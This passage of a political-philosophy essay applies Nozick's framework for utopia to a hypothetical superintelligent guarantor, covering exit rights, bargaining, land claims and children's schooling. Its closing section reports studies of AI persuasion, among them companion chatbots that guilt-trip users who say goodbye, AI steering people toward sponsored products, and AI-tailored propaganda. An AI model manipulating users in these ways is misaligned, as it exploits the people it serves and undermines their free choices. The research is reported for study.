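The elders may say that the city's nightclubs harm them too, although no noise reaches the town. Langlois uses the term "moralism", from the economics of law, for a spillover that consists only of information, such as the outrage someone feels on learning that a stranger has sold a kidney. Nozick denied that such distress is harm. Langlois accepts that it is a real loss, but opposes letting people sue over it for a practical reason. Physical intrusions are usually easy to verify, while nobody can measure how much the elders suffer. If the guarantor paid people for their distress, they would have a reason to invent it.

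Langlois doubts that artificial intelligence could solve this problem, since such harms often involve people's fundamental values. A superintelligence might still be able to tell real outrage from pretence. But even then, paying for outrage would be a mistake, because communities could profit by teaching their children to feel more of it.

Langlois uses a simple game to compare freedom with mutual vetoes. Let *V* be what each of two groups gains from living openly by its own identity, and *e* what it loses when the other does the same. If both are free to live as they like, each gets *V* − *e*. If each can veto the other's way of life, both use the veto and each gets 0. When *V* is 5 and *e* is 3, freedom is better for both groups because each gets 2. When *e* rises to 8, freedom leaves each with −3, so both would be better off with the vetoes.

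Nozick's framework gives people a third option, which is to reduce *e* by living apart. Langlois expects people to sort themselves into groups for this reason. But he also notes that meeting different kinds of people may increase tolerance, and living only among similar people may reduce it. In that case, people in the town and the city would seldom offend each other, but they would take greater offence when it happened.

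Alexander treats messages sent across a border differently, letting each community decide what it receives. The elders may keep the city's films out of the town, but they can't make the city stop filming. This rule is sensible because the guarantor can check whether a broadcast reached the town, much as it would check for waste in the river.

However, the rule treats the whole town as one listener. Suppose a man in the town orders a radio from the city. If the guarantor seizes it at the border, it is protecting the town from one of its own members, who wanted to listen. In a section of *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026), Aaron Aggarwal calls this difficulty the symmetry problem. Closed borders and information filters can stop a stronger culture from absorbing a weaker one, but they also trap the weaker culture's members, suppress dissent and prevent the community from learning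 that it has been wrong about something. One culture may spread everywhere if every community removes its barriers, while perfecting them all would seal the communities off from one another.

Frankfurt had an early enclosure of this kind, though outsiders imposed it. Langlois recounts that from the fifteenth century the city confined its Jews to a section of street a quarter of a mile long and about twelve feet wide. Inside, they followed their own laws and customs and punished departures from orthodoxy. Someone who cared only about preserving different cultures might have called this a success.

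Aggarwal thinks a tolerable middle exists only if communities can defend themselves selectively, and that nobody yet knows whether they can. One selective rule would let the town block whatever the city sends unasked, but not what a resident requests. This rule would work against loudspeakers on the border, but might not against what Ramsahoye calls precision propaganda, which AI would tailor to each person's psychological weaknesses. A single such message might make a resident ask for the rest.

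Ramsahoye argues that if such weapons outpace the defences against them, the system will have to exclude or even eliminate cultures that try to spread their values everywhere, because containing them won't be enough. A guarantor should not adopt this rule, because it would shut out Nozick's missionaries, who use only persuasion. It would be better to regulate the methods these cultures use than their ambitions. A minimal state already punishes fraud, so it could stop the city from forging letters from a resident's relatives. Manipulation that involves no lies is much harder to define. One commenter on the night-watchman essay feared that drawing the line between legitimate and illegitimate influence even slightly wrong could cause lock-in.

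### Threats to do something legal

Communities can also pressure each other by threatening to do things they have every right to do. The night watchman is supposed to prevent the American threat to draw pictures of Muhammad, for example. But drawing the pictures would break no rule, so it is unclear why it would be wrong to offer not to draw them.

Nozick's account of blackmail distinguishes ordinary trade from extortion. Suppose your neighbour plans to put up an ugly building on his own land. If he really wants it, paying him not to build is an ordinary trade. But if he drew up the plans only so that you would pay him to drop them, the deal leaves you no better off than if such deals were impossible, because then he would have had no reason to make the plans. By this test, the American threat is extortion, since the United States has no other reason to draw the pictures.

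The test depends on motives, which are hard to prove and can change. Nozick conceded that a writer who delights in revealing secrets may charge more for keeping them than one who doesn't, and a government could presumably develop a motive that lets it charge more. His examples also leave unclear how much someone may charge. Suppose the town really wants a dam for a mill that would earn 30 a year, and asks the city for 300 not to build it. The neighbour with the ugly building may apparently bargain for whatever he can get. But an author who has discovered someone's secret may charge only the royalties he would lose by leaving it out of his book, and by that standard the town could ask for only 30.

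Threats of force are easier to deal with than threats to do something legal. A gangster who sells you his promise not to hurt you can't defend himself by saying that he enjoys hurting people, because he has no right to hurt you. The guarantor can therefore ban every threat to invade without asking about motives. A broad ban on threats to do something legal would be a mistake because, as one commenter on the essay objected, most negotiating tactics use leverage over the other side and so are underhanded in some sense.

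### Bargaining without war

A ban on war changes what each side can expect if talks fail, so it affects the terms they agree on even if they would never have fought.

Suppose the town and the city are dividing river water worth 100. If they fought over it, the city would have a 70 percent chance of winning all the water, and the war would cost each side 20. Fighting would therefore be worth 50 to the city and 10 to the town. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gives the city more than 50 and the town more than 10.

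Suppose the guarantor bans war and rules that if talks fail, everyone keeps what they have. The town is upstream and already has a dam, so it can hold back all the water and refuse every offer. The city's army used to guarantee it the equivalent of 50, but now guarantees it nothing. If the guarantor instead divides the water equally when talks fail, neither side has to accept less than 50. The guarantor's fallback rule affects the outcome as much as the armies did.

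What a community could win by fighting also affects whether it will agree to have a guarantor. A city that could get 50 by fighting has no reason to accept a guarantor that leaves it with nothing, unless it gains enough from peace in other ways. The founders could persuade the city by promising it at least 50, but that would reward it for its army. The weaker side also gains from a ban on war, but it has less to threaten with if the terms are bad.

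Some economic pressure would remain legal. The city could stop buying the town's leather until the town released more water, and could refuse to trade with anyone who still bought the leather. Nozick considered even this second kind of boycott perfectly legitimate, though he expected large boycotts to collapse because people can profit by breaking them. Economic strength would matter more as armies became less important. This is a great improvement on war, but the commune might not feel much safer, because it depends on the city for medicine.

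### Clear cases and arbitration

The commenter who asked about squatting concluded that the night watchman would fail, because nobody can describe international politics in simple rules without loopholes. The natural reply is that a rule can be useful even if some cases are unclear. The guarantor can stop a marching army or an engineered virus at once, and send disputes over fields, rivers and threats to arbitration. The essay's author similarly proposes that a court-like body or the ASI itself resolve ambiguities in the night watchman's duties.

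Arbitration would also provide the fallback that bargaining needs. If the town and the city both expect an arbitrator to split the water equally, neither will accept much less than half. But the arbitrator needs a standard, and one standard the essay suggests is a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to their power, worked out by the ASI. Applied to the river, this would give the city more water because it has the larger army, so the threat of war would still shape the result after war had become impossible.

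While a case is pending, the guarantor has to keep the peace, and the simplest way is to forbid both sides from changing the situation by force. The commune keeps farming the disputed field, and the tannery keeps working. This gives the side that benefits from the current situation a reason to delay, so the town might be happy for its case to last twenty years. The guarantor could weaken that incentive by making the tannery pay for all the damage since the day the city complained.

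Another commenter doubted that an impartial judge would help much, because powerful states have rarely deferred to one, even though impartial people were available. A guarantor strong enough to enforce its rulings would solve part of this problem, since states would have to obey it once they had accepted it, but they would still have to accept it first. A ban on force during arbitration would protect Taiwan without deciding whose it is. China could keep pressing its claim by argument and trade, but it would have to give up the option of invading without knowing how the arbitrator would rule.

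## The right to leave and a place to go

Besides preventing invasions, Nozick's guarantor must enforce the right of exit, a member's right to leave a community. Preventing every invasion would not help a woman whose own town won't let her go. In the easiest case, enforcing the right takes a few officers at the town gate. It is harder when the community has a fair claim on the person leaving, or when no other community will take them.

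### What a leaver owes

Nozick raised the main difficulties in a few lines and left them unsolved. One concerns education. Suppose a commune spent 60,000 on training its doctor, who promised in return to work there for ten years. After four years, she wants to move to the city. The guarantor could make her stay for the other six, or it could let her go and make her repay 36,000, the part of the cost she hasn't worked off. Courts usually make employees who break a contract pay damages and don't force them to keep working, which seems right for communities too.

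But the commune could write a penalty of 600,000 into the contract, and that debt would keep the doctor from leaving. If the guarantor limits the debt to the cost of the training, it interferes with terms that both sides accepted, which a minimal state isn't supposed to do. The limit is still the better rule, because the framework can't work if communities can make leaving unaffordable.

Nozick was discussing someone who had made an explicit promise, which a woman who went to the commune's school as a child never did. Alexander's extra tax on people who leave a community after benefiting from its high taxes doesn't depend on a promise, so it might fall on her too. The tax is fair for parents who moved in for the schools and left when their children had finished, but it would be unfair to bill a young adult for an upbringing that other people chose for her.

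Family duties are easiest to enforce when they concern money. If a father moves to the city, the guarantor can make him keep supporting the children he left in the commune. A rule that parents must stay until their children grow up would confine many adults for twenty years or more. In communities that leave child-rearing to women, most of those confined would be women. The guarantor should therefore collect the payments and let the parent go, even though money can't replace everything the children lose.

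The right to leave is harder to apply when people are fleeing punishment. Suppose two men run away from a religious town, one because he stole a neighbour's savings and the other because the elders want to jail him for five years for lending out a banned novel. If the guarantor sends back everyone whom a community accuses of an offence, the elders can stop people from leaving by making it an offence to plan to leave. But if it sends back nobody, thieves can escape punishment by moving to another community.

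Extradition treaties between countries often cover only acts that are crimes in both places. The guarantor could adapt this rule by returning only people accused of force, theft or fraud, which it forbids everywhere. The town could still expel the man who lent the novel, but it couldn't jail him if he would rather leave. This would change every community's law, since nobody would have to accept a penalty heavier than exile for a purely local offence.

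A community can also change after people have joined it, and the option of leaving doesn't excuse every change. Nozick remarked that friends of liberty never thought the existence of America made the practices of Czarist Russia legitimate. He relied on members to write compensation for such changes into their contracts when they join.

Such a clause would make majorities more careful. If the commune owes 10,000 to each member who objects to a ban on music, and 30 of its 200 members object, the other 170 have to find 300,000, or about 1,800 each. They will pass the ban only if they want it enough to pay that. But any member could collect 10,000 by pretending to object. The commune could prevent this by paying only people who actually leave, but then a music lover who can't bear to leave would get nothing.

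### Contracts to stay for life

Nozick believed that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, and would also let him bind himself never to do so. People could also use the framework to contract out of it. If everyone did, he wrote, the framework would not operate until the next generation came of age. A guarantor that enforced such contracts would sometimes have to return people to communities they had fled.

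Bader shows that this conflicts with the argument of Part III. A man might promise at twenty to live in the religious town for the rest of his life, then lose his faith at forty. On Nozick's theory of rights, the elders may force him to keep the promise, and this isn't coercion because he gave up his right to leave. Bader calls this a moralised conception of coercion, since one has to know who is in the right before one can say whether anyone was coerced.

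The argument from utopia uses a non-moralised conception of coercion, on which force that keeps the man in the town is coercion whatever he signed. He no longer thinks the town is the best community, and his staying there under guard does not show otherwise. So the argument from utopia requires that he be free to go, even though Nozick's theory of rights forbids him to break his promise.

In one respect, though, the argument from utopia protects people less than a right would. Bader points out that the argument rules out a ban on leaving only if someone under the ban wants to leave. A guarantor couldn't use this as a rule, because it can't tell when a contented person changes her mind. People who are forbidden to leave also have little reason to find out what other communities are like. The guarantor therefore needs a rule that leaves everyone free to go, including those who don't want to.

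It is less obvious that the rule should override contracts, because some people want to bind themselves. A convert may value a lifelong vow because he can't take it back, and a small group settling a remote island may not dare to start unless everyone is committed to staying. But if these promises were enforceable, communities would collect them when their members were most enthusiastic, and the framework could disappear for a generation without anyone breaking a rule.

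A reasonable compromise is to enforce promises to stay by requiring notice and limited damages, but never by forcing a person to return. The convert can still take his vow, though only his conscience will hold him to it, and the islanders can still ask each other for a deposit. Nozick would probably have rejected this ban on forced return, because it stops people from making a contract they want to make. But it is hard to see how the framework could remain voluntary without it.

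### Whether an open gate is enough

Kukathas thinks that Nozick's utopia is achievable only without a state, and he would require little of communities beyond letting people leave. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society, which he compares to a sea with many islands. The members of each island set its rules and can enforce them on one another, and people who won't comply leave or face exclusion.

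Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that this society is liberal because people can create islands and move between them, and that the islands themselves don't have to be liberal. Norton adds that most liberals consider freedom of association and exit necessary, but that Kukathas is unusual in also considering them sufficient.

The legal philosopher Leslie Green objected to this kind of view in *Internal Minorities and Their Rights* (1995). Leaving a religion or a culture is very different from leaving a club. A woman who leaves can lose her family and much of her sense of who she is, so the mere possibility of leaving doesn't show that she stays voluntarily.

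In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that women often have the least realistic chance of leaving. Many groups give girls less schooling than boys, marry them young and raise them for a subordinate role. The people with the most reason to leave may therefore be the least able to. They also have less influence if they stay, because a group has more reason to listen to members who might leave.

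Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's aim of protecting freedom of conscience but think his theory fails to achieve it. They argue that a right not to be coerced when one wants to leave is not enough unless people also have the capabilities to use it.

Defenders of the bare right can reply that people may lose a great deal by leaving without anyone being at fault. The best-paid surgeon in the free-market city would give up a fortune by joining the commune, but nobody thinks the city is forcing him to stay. If a woman left the religious town, much of her loss would be the company of people who no longer wanted to see her, and the guarantor couldn't prevent that without forcing them to be her friends.

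They can also point to the danger of giving the guarantor a duty to make exit realistic. If its officials may change anything that discourages people from leaving, they could change the town's schools, then its marriages and eventually its sermons. The danger is greater if the officials come from a majority that has long despised the group.

These replies are good, but they don't rule out every kind of help. The guarantor can offer an adult a ticket out, a safe place to stay and a few months' rent without changing any of the town's rules, and Kukathas's defenders could object only to the cost. Okin's points about schooling and early marriage are harder to address, because there the obstacle is the town's way of life, and a ticket won't give a woman of thirty the education she missed. Much of that harm happens to girls before they are old enough to choose to leave, so it is a stronger reason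 for rules about childhood than for a broader right for adults.

Even with plenty of help, some people who can leave still face a painful choice. If a woman loves the town but its church won't let her preach, she can move away and preach elsewhere or stay and give up preaching. Kukathas has to accept this, and so does Nozick, who let the commune refuse an exemption to a member who wanted to stay among her friends.

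### What people leave with

When a community owns everything, its members may have the right to leave but no realistic way to do so. The Supreme Court of Canada considered such a community in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970). The Hutterites are a Christian group whose farming colonies hold all property in common. A colony in Manitoba had expelled two members who had joined another church, and they sued for a share of the assets they had helped to build up. The court refused, upholding the colony's religious autonomy and its rule that people who left took nothing. Justice Pigeon dissented, arguing that religious freedom includes the freedom to change one's religion and that the colony's rule made this almost impossible.

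Kukathas's bare right to leave seems to support the majority, since the colony wasn't stopping the two men from leaving. Green and Okin would have more sympathy with Pigeon. A man who has worked on a colony's land for thirty years and leaves without savings is free to go, but he may not know how he will support himself the next month.

Paying every leaver a full share, however, could cause a rush to leave. Suppose the commune's farm is worth 20 million, or 100,000 for each of its 200 members. If forty people leave together, the commune has to find 4 million, perhaps by selling a fifth of its land in a hurry. Members who fear the land will sell for a bad price may then hurry to leave before the money runs out, as depositors do in a bank run.

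Israel's kibbutzim provide evidence that shared property can discourage people from leaving a community. In *The Limits of Equality* (2008) and related work, the economist Ran Abramitzky studied who joins and leaves kibbutzim, which traditionally divided income equally. Equal sharing insures members against low earnings, but it also gives the highest earners a reason to leave. Members traditionally couldn't take a share of the kibbutz's property when they left, which gave them a reason to stay.

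Suppose each member gets 30 a year from the pooled earnings and 15 from the housing and other property the kibbutz owns. An engineer who could earn 40 in Tel Aviv is better off staying. If a financial crisis cuts the benefit of the property to 5, staying is worth only 35, so she leaves. Because the kibbutz has lost its highest earner, everyone else's share of the pooled earnings falls, which gives the next most productive member more reason to go.

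Abramitzky found roughly this pattern in the kibbutzim. More educated and skilled members were more likely to leave, and people who joined tended to have earned less beforehand than others like them. After the kibbutzim's severe financial crisis in the 1980s, the wealthier ones kept more of their members and stayed closer to equal sharing.

The guarantor's rule about property therefore isn't neutral between ways of life. If the engineer could take her share of the property when she left, she would have 55, 40 from her job and 15 from the share, so she would leave even the prosperous kibbutz, which gives her 45. A right to a full share would make equal communities very difficult to maintain, while a rule that leavers get nothing would help them survive, partly by making their members afraid to go.

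A modest fixed payment would be better than either rule. If the commune had to pay each leaver 20,000, enough to live on while looking for work, forty departures would cost it 800,000, or 4 percent of what the farm is worth. The commune could survive this, and the Hutterites who sued would have had something to start with. Communities would rightly see the payment as interference with their joint ownership, but the interference is small and worth accepting because it gives people without savings a right of exit they can use.

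### Those who stay behind

When the engineer leaves, the people who stay become poorer. The philosopher Ryan Muldoon thinks that writers who want people to settle disagreements by moving apart often ignore this kind of loss. His *Local Diversity and Polycentric Democracy* discusses systems in which several bodies make rules, so that people can choose among towns or private clubs instead of fighting over one policy for everyone. He considers this a promising way to deal with deep disagreement, but he thinks it can leave people outside the bargain worse off.

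Towns need a minimum number of people. If the commune's clinic costs 60,000 a year, 200 members pay 300 each, but the share rises to 500 when 120 remain and to 1,000 when 60 remain. Each departure gives the others another reason to leave. Muldoon expects the people with the most money or flexibility to go first. Those who remain may have liked the town most, but they lose both the town and the means to move somewhere better.

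People in a dying town also have no say in this, because the choices that affect them are made by people who are no longer their fellow citizens. Members of a permanent minority can at least try to persuade the majority they live with. Rich towns can harm poor ones in a similar way without meaning to, for example by attracting the best teachers with higher salaries. The poor town's children are then less likely to ever earn enough to leave.

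American figures suggest that even in a rich country where people have a legal right to move, many who want to move don't. Muldoon reports that about 20 percent of Americans moved each year during the 1960s and about 10 percent do now, with only about 3.5 percent moving beyond their own county. Of people who say they want to move, only about one in five does. Some of them just want a nicer house, so the figures don't show that four-fifths of would-be movers are stuck in communities they dislike.

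Muldoon concludes that people need a positive right to movement, meaning they should be helped to move as well as allowed to. The help might be cash, or a service that matches people with communities and employers that suit them. He admits that this could make a failing town collapse faster. Public money could keep basic services running there, but people would still have reasons to leave. The state could also help two similar failing towns merge, though many residents would refuse to give up their homes for a place that was only similar.

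None of this justifies holding the doctor in the commune. Her neighbours' loss is real, but they have no right to her life, and keeping her would destroy the only evidence the commune has that people want to live there. Their loss is a better reason to help them move too, though a minimal state couldn't tax anyone to pay for it.

### Somewhere to go

A person who can leave still needs a place that will take her, and no community in Nozick's framework has to admit anyone. Nobody in the valley can create a new world by imagining it, as people can in his model. The communities there will compete for a young doctor, but they may all refuse a sick man of seventy who has just left the religious town with nothing.

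*Thinking About Groups* (2017), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, describes how refusals that may each be harmless can add up. In its example, an association of white people shuns a family it doesn't want to be in the same room with, and ostracises any white person who won't join in. Everyone is only exercising freedom of association, but the result resembles apartheid and could last indefinitely. The family has a right to get away from the association, but in practice it has nowhere to go.

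Communities may also refuse people they have plenty of room for, because exclusivity can be part of what they offer their members. Muldoon notes that golf clubs often keep their membership well below what their courses could hold. A club that only wanted to share its costs would admit more people, so the members presumably value being exclusive. He also points out that American homeowners' associations began largely as a way of guaranteeing that no black people would ever live in a new neighbourhood.

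In Nozick's view, the unwanted man has no right to other people's cooperation, but the limit on owning the last water hole gives him some protection. By the same reasoning, Nozick wrote, someone who owns the only island in an area may not order a castaway off it as a trespasser. The limit also applies to owners who act independently. If every landowner in the valley turned the same man away, he would have nowhere to stand, and their property rights would have to be limited to some extent.

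This protection is very limited. The castaway may stay on the island, but he gets no house and no say in how the owner runs the island. Nozick compared people's position with life in a world without private property, which he thought was so poor that hardly anyone could complain of being worse off. The French socialist Charles Fourier had wanted society to guarantee everyone a minimum, because civilisation had taken away their freedom to hunt, gather and pasture animals. Nozick replied that society would owe this compensation only to people for whom civilisation was a net loss.

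Alexander's neutral capital admits anyone, so nobody's exit depends on finding a community that wants them. It is the only remedy that works for a person on their own with no money or friends. But it would be expensive, because other communities could send away the people who cost them most and leave the capital to look after them.

The capital would also have residents who had no alternative. A man whom every other community has refused hasn't really consented to the capital's rules, so for him it is much more like a nation. If it banned books or prescribed a religion, he could escape only by leaving the archipelago. Its rules therefore have to be about as liberal as those Nozick would have demanded of a state, so the guarantor can't be neutral about how to run this community.

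The guarantor could instead require every community to take a quota of unwanted people. This would share the burden more evenly, but it would badly damage small communities that depend on shared beliefs. Muldoon suggests a gentler approach for clubs, which might give up their right to exclude people in exchange for lower taxes or some other benefit. The guarantor could offer communities the same trade. The free-market city might accept it, while the religious town could keep excluding people and pay the full tax.

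### Land for new communities

People who don't fit into any existing community may want to found their own. UniGov's free ships help a hundred would-be monks much more than they help one. The monks also need uninhabited land to sail to, and their settlement has to offer a decent life without the large markets and established institutions of older communities.

*exit voice and empire* (Constantin, 2014) argues that these advantages of size often give people a reason to push for change from within ("voice") instead of leaving. Shifting a hugely successful group slightly towards one's own views may be worth more than building something from scratch. Constantin cites Roman roads and the metric system as benefits of large unified institutions. A guarantor could extend some of these benefits to small communities by keeping roads and trade open to them, but a settlement of a hundred people would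 still have no university hospital.

The more basic problem is that uninhabited land runs out. If the archipelago had room for a thousand times its present population, and its population grew by 1 percent a year, it would be full in about 700 years. Growth might stop long before then, as it has in many rich countries, but it might not stop everywhere. A community that started with 1 percent of the population and grew by 2 percent a year, while the rest of the population stayed the same size, would outnumber all the others combined after about 230 years. Its members could still leave for other communities, but if most of them stayed, it would need more and more land.

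The first communities can take all the land even without population growth. If the first ten claim every island, the eleventh has to buy one or do without. The guarantor could give each person an equal claim on the value of land and let founders pool their claims. Nozick cites an estimate by the economist David Friedman that the rent of unimproved land and the price of raw materials in the ground make up at most 5 percent of American national income. Shared equally, this would give each person at most 5 percent of the average income each year. That could pay for a move, or for a small settlement if enough founders saved up.

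Space offers far more room, but not enough for a population that keeps growing at a steady rate forever. If ships spread outwards in all directions at a constant speed, the volume they have reached grows with the cube of the time. Between the thousandth and the two-thousandth year, that volume becomes eight times as large, while a population growing by 1 percent a year becomes about 21,000 times as large. So unless growth slows, new communities will eventually find that others have already claimed everything within reach.

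*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a ban on premature claims to space, which would leave room for later generations, but it acknowledges that it has no worked-out account of how to open space to claims over time. A delay keeps options open, but the guarantor will eventually have to decide who gets what. If it simply lifts the ban, the race for galaxies will start then, and the communities with the fastest ships will win.

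Nozick's theory of property suggests one way to limit the winners' claims. Suppose someone finds a valuable medicine in a remote place and takes all of it. At first, this deprives nobody, since nobody else would have found it. Over time, it becomes more likely that others would have, so Nozick suggested that the finder's right might weaken, for example through a limit on what he can bequeath. He defended time limits on patents similarly. By the same reasoning, colonists who reach a star a thousand years before anyone else could have exclusive use of it for a thousand years. After that, they would have to let newcomers settle on land they weren't using. This rule would give the colonists a reason to fill the land with pointless buildings before the deadline, so the guarantor would also need to define what counts as use.

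Another option is to divide space into personal shares that people could trade, as in the epilogue to *AI 2040*. This would let a poor group of founders start a community without asking anyone's permission, at least if they hadn't already sold their shares. It is harder to decide what to give people born later. If the guarantor gives every newborn an equal share, it has to take something from everyone else, and communities can gain territory by having more children. In Tim Underwood's novel *The Accord*, something like the night watchman rules permanently over a world like Alexander's archipelago. A commenter on the night-watchman essay would like the future to be governed roughly this way, but disagrees with the novel's choices about population.

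The guarantor could avoid rewarding growth by making children inherit their shares from their parents. In a community where every couple has two children, each child would get as much as each parent had. In one where every couple has four, the shares would halve with each generation, and after ten generations each person would have about a thousandth of an original share. This would be fair to the other communities, but hard on a woman born into the tenth generation who wanted to leave and found her own community, because her ancestors' decisions would have left her very little to start it with.

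## Children, manipulated adults and created minds

No matter how the guarantor divides land, a right of exit protects only people who know about it, are capable of wanting to leave, and are able to do so. A nine-year-old in the religious town may never have heard of the city. Somebody may have removed an adult's wish to leave. A mind that runs on the commune's computers can't leave unless its owner moves it.

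### What children must know

Adults in the religious town accepted its ban on books when they joined, but children born there never agreed to it. Nozick opposed compulsory information programmes for adults, which he saw as restrictions meant to correct supposed defects in how people decide, but he wanted children to learn what other communities exist. He also saw why communities would object, since parents might think it important that their children not know about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away.

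UniGov's compulsory class would describe the other communities and give every child what Alexander calls "a basic non-brainwashed view of the world". The worldview teaching is the most contentious part of the class, because the elders think their own teaching is the true view and the city has brainwashed its residents. Alexander concedes he has no perfect solution. He imagines that the archipelago's Christians are proud of UniGov and don't see it as atheists trying to steal their children. That assumption avoids much of the problem, since UniGov sends teachers to those children and flies out the ones who ask to go.

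A similar dispute led to the US Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three fathers from the Amish, a Christian group who farm and live apart from the modern world, stopped sending their children after the eighth grade, at age fourteen or fifteen. A county court convicted the fathers and fined them five dollars each.

The Amish accepted schooling through eighth grade because their children needed to read the Bible, farm and deal with outsiders. They objected to high school because it encouraged competition and worldly success in the years when a child had to learn Amish work and faith. John Hostetler, a scholar of the Amish, testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy their communities in the United States.

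Wisconsin argued, much as Nozick might have, that exempting Amish children from two more years of school could let parents take away a child's chance to choose intelligently between Amish life and the outside world. The Court ruled for the parents, reasoning that if the state could require those years for this reason, it would largely influence, and might even determine, the child's religious future. But keeping a child at home for those two years also shapes her religious future, in her parents' favour, so the Court was deciding whether the state or her parents would have that influence.

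Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that his colleagues had weighed only the interests of the parents and the state. A child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and he thought the courts should ask the child. Fifteen-year-old Frieda Yoder had testified that she left school because of her own religion, so Douglas agreed with the decision about her father. Nobody had asked the other two children for their views, so he dissented from the decision about their fathers. The majority answered that Wisconsin had never accused the parents of keeping children out of school against the children's wishes, and it left that question open.

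Asking the child is a good rule when she already wants something else. It helps less with a child who has never seen a high school, and it may require a fourteen-year-old to contradict her father in court. The guarantor should first make sure children know about other ways of life, and then give them a private way to say what they want.

Many Amish children did leave. Douglas cited a rate of 30 percent in one Pennsylvania church and reports of up to 50 percent elsewhere, so they evidently learned enough about the outside world to choose it without going to high school. Justice White, who sided with the parents, was more concerned about how those who left would live. Some might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers, which would require formal training. He thought the case was close, and said it would have been very different if the Amish had refused all schooling.

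Someone can therefore know that the city exists and still be unable to live there. Nozick required only the knowledge, which takes much less time to teach. A class of one hour a week, forty weeks a year, from the age of ten to sixteen would take 240 hours, compared with 2,160 for two years of high school at six hours a day, 180 days a year. But a girl who has heard of the city and can't read will struggle there, so the guarantor should also require the kind of basic schooling the Amish accepted.

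The fathers' lawyer had suggested a compromise that Pennsylvania already used. Amish children of high-school age there spent three hours a week studying subjects such as English and mathematics with an Amish teacher, and otherwise worked on the farm and in the home. Wisconsin refused because this wasn't equivalent to ordinary schooling. A guarantor could accept such a plan for the basic subjects, but it couldn't rely on the town's teachers to describe the city, because they have a reason to make it sound terrible.

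The guarantor couldn't adopt the Court's reasoning unchanged, because the exemption was only for religious beliefs. The Court said Henry Thoreau, who withdrew to Walden Pond for philosophical reasons, would not have qualified. A guarantor that exempted the religious town but not the commune would favour one kind of ideal over another.

### Whether the class can be neutral

The Supreme Court relied on Yoder again in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). A school board in Maryland had stopped letting parents withdraw their children from lessons that used LGBTQ-inclusive storybooks. The Court ruled 6–3 that the parents were likely to win their case and were entitled to a preliminary injunction (Bomboy, 2025, *Supreme Court rules parents can opt out children from LGBTQ storybooks*).

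The justices disagreed about whether the lessons merely exposed children to other views. SCOTUSblog reports that the majority thought the lessons went further, because they presented some values as things to celebrate and contrary values as things to reject. Some of the children were only five. According to Religion News Service, Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that mere exposure to beliefs contrary to one's own does not violate anyone's religious freedom.

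A guarantor could satisfy much of both views by having the teacher describe the city without praising it. The teacher could explain what people there do for a living, how they marry and what newcomers find hard. Each community could write its own description, and the guarantor would remove only the lies. But the guarantor couldn't let parents withdraw their children from these lessons, as the Court allowed in Maryland, because the parents most likely to do so are those whose children know least about the alternatives.

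Even this class would not be neutral in its effects. The elders believe that leaving the town means damnation, but a list of communities presents their town as one option among many. The guarantor can't prove them wrong, and can only answer that their daughter is a separate person who will one day decide where to live and can't choose a place she has never heard of.

### How dissent disappears

Adults who know about the alternatives can still stop wanting to pursue them. Suppose 20 of a commune's 200 members want to move to the city. If the commune lets them go, everyone who remains will want to stay. The same will be true if the commune kills the 20 or drugs them until they love equal sharing.

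Bader points out that the stability test can't distinguish between these cases. A community passes if none of its present members would rather belong to another one. The dead are no longer members, and the twenty who took the drugs now want to stay. Forbidding the commune to hold people by force doesn't solve the problem, because it no longer needs force to keep them. A drugged member may even hate the idea of brainwashing and wish for a world without it, but the community still passes because she wouldn't rather live in another one.

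Under Nozick's theory of property, people are entitled to what they hold only if they got it through a series of just steps, so a thief doesn't become the owner by killing everyone with a better claim. Bader finds no similar restriction in Part III on how people come to be content.

One repair would be to count the wishes of everyone who belonged to the commune before it began dealing with its dissenters. That would rule out killing the twenty dissenters or drugging them against their will. But this rule would also count it against the commune if one of them honestly changed his mind after a long talk with his neighbours. The guarantor therefore needs a further rule about how communities may change people's minds.

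A minimal state already forbids killing, forced drugging and lies that amount to fraud. These prohibitions close most of the gap if the guarantor enforces them inside communities as well as between them, though the reason for them has to come from outside the stability test. They don't cover someone who changes people's minds just by arguing extraordinarily well.

### Persuasion by AI

Recent experiments show how persuasive AI systems have become. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated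 to politics.

Across the first two experiments, AI moved people's ratings by about 14 points compared with that group. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points in the first experiment, even though they had researched the issues and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points in a later experiment. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

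The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims had more effect, whether or not the claims were accurate. People's sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

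*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which a conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported it. A community might therefore find it easier to get loyal members to sign contracts with long notice periods than to win over its dissenters.

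Commercial systems use, or could use, such techniques too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose among five books after talking to an AI. Under the most effective of five set-ups, 61 percent chose a sponsored book, compared with the 20 percent expected from random choice. Under the least effective, 22 percent did, which could easily be chance. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) is closer to the problem of exit. Researchers had an AI pose as a user of six companion apps and say goodbye, then collected 1,200 replies. Some chatbots suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and others ignored the goodbye.

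None of this amounts to brainwashing. In the surveys that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues repeated five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month. Changing someone's view of a policy is probably also easier than making her love a town she wants to leave.

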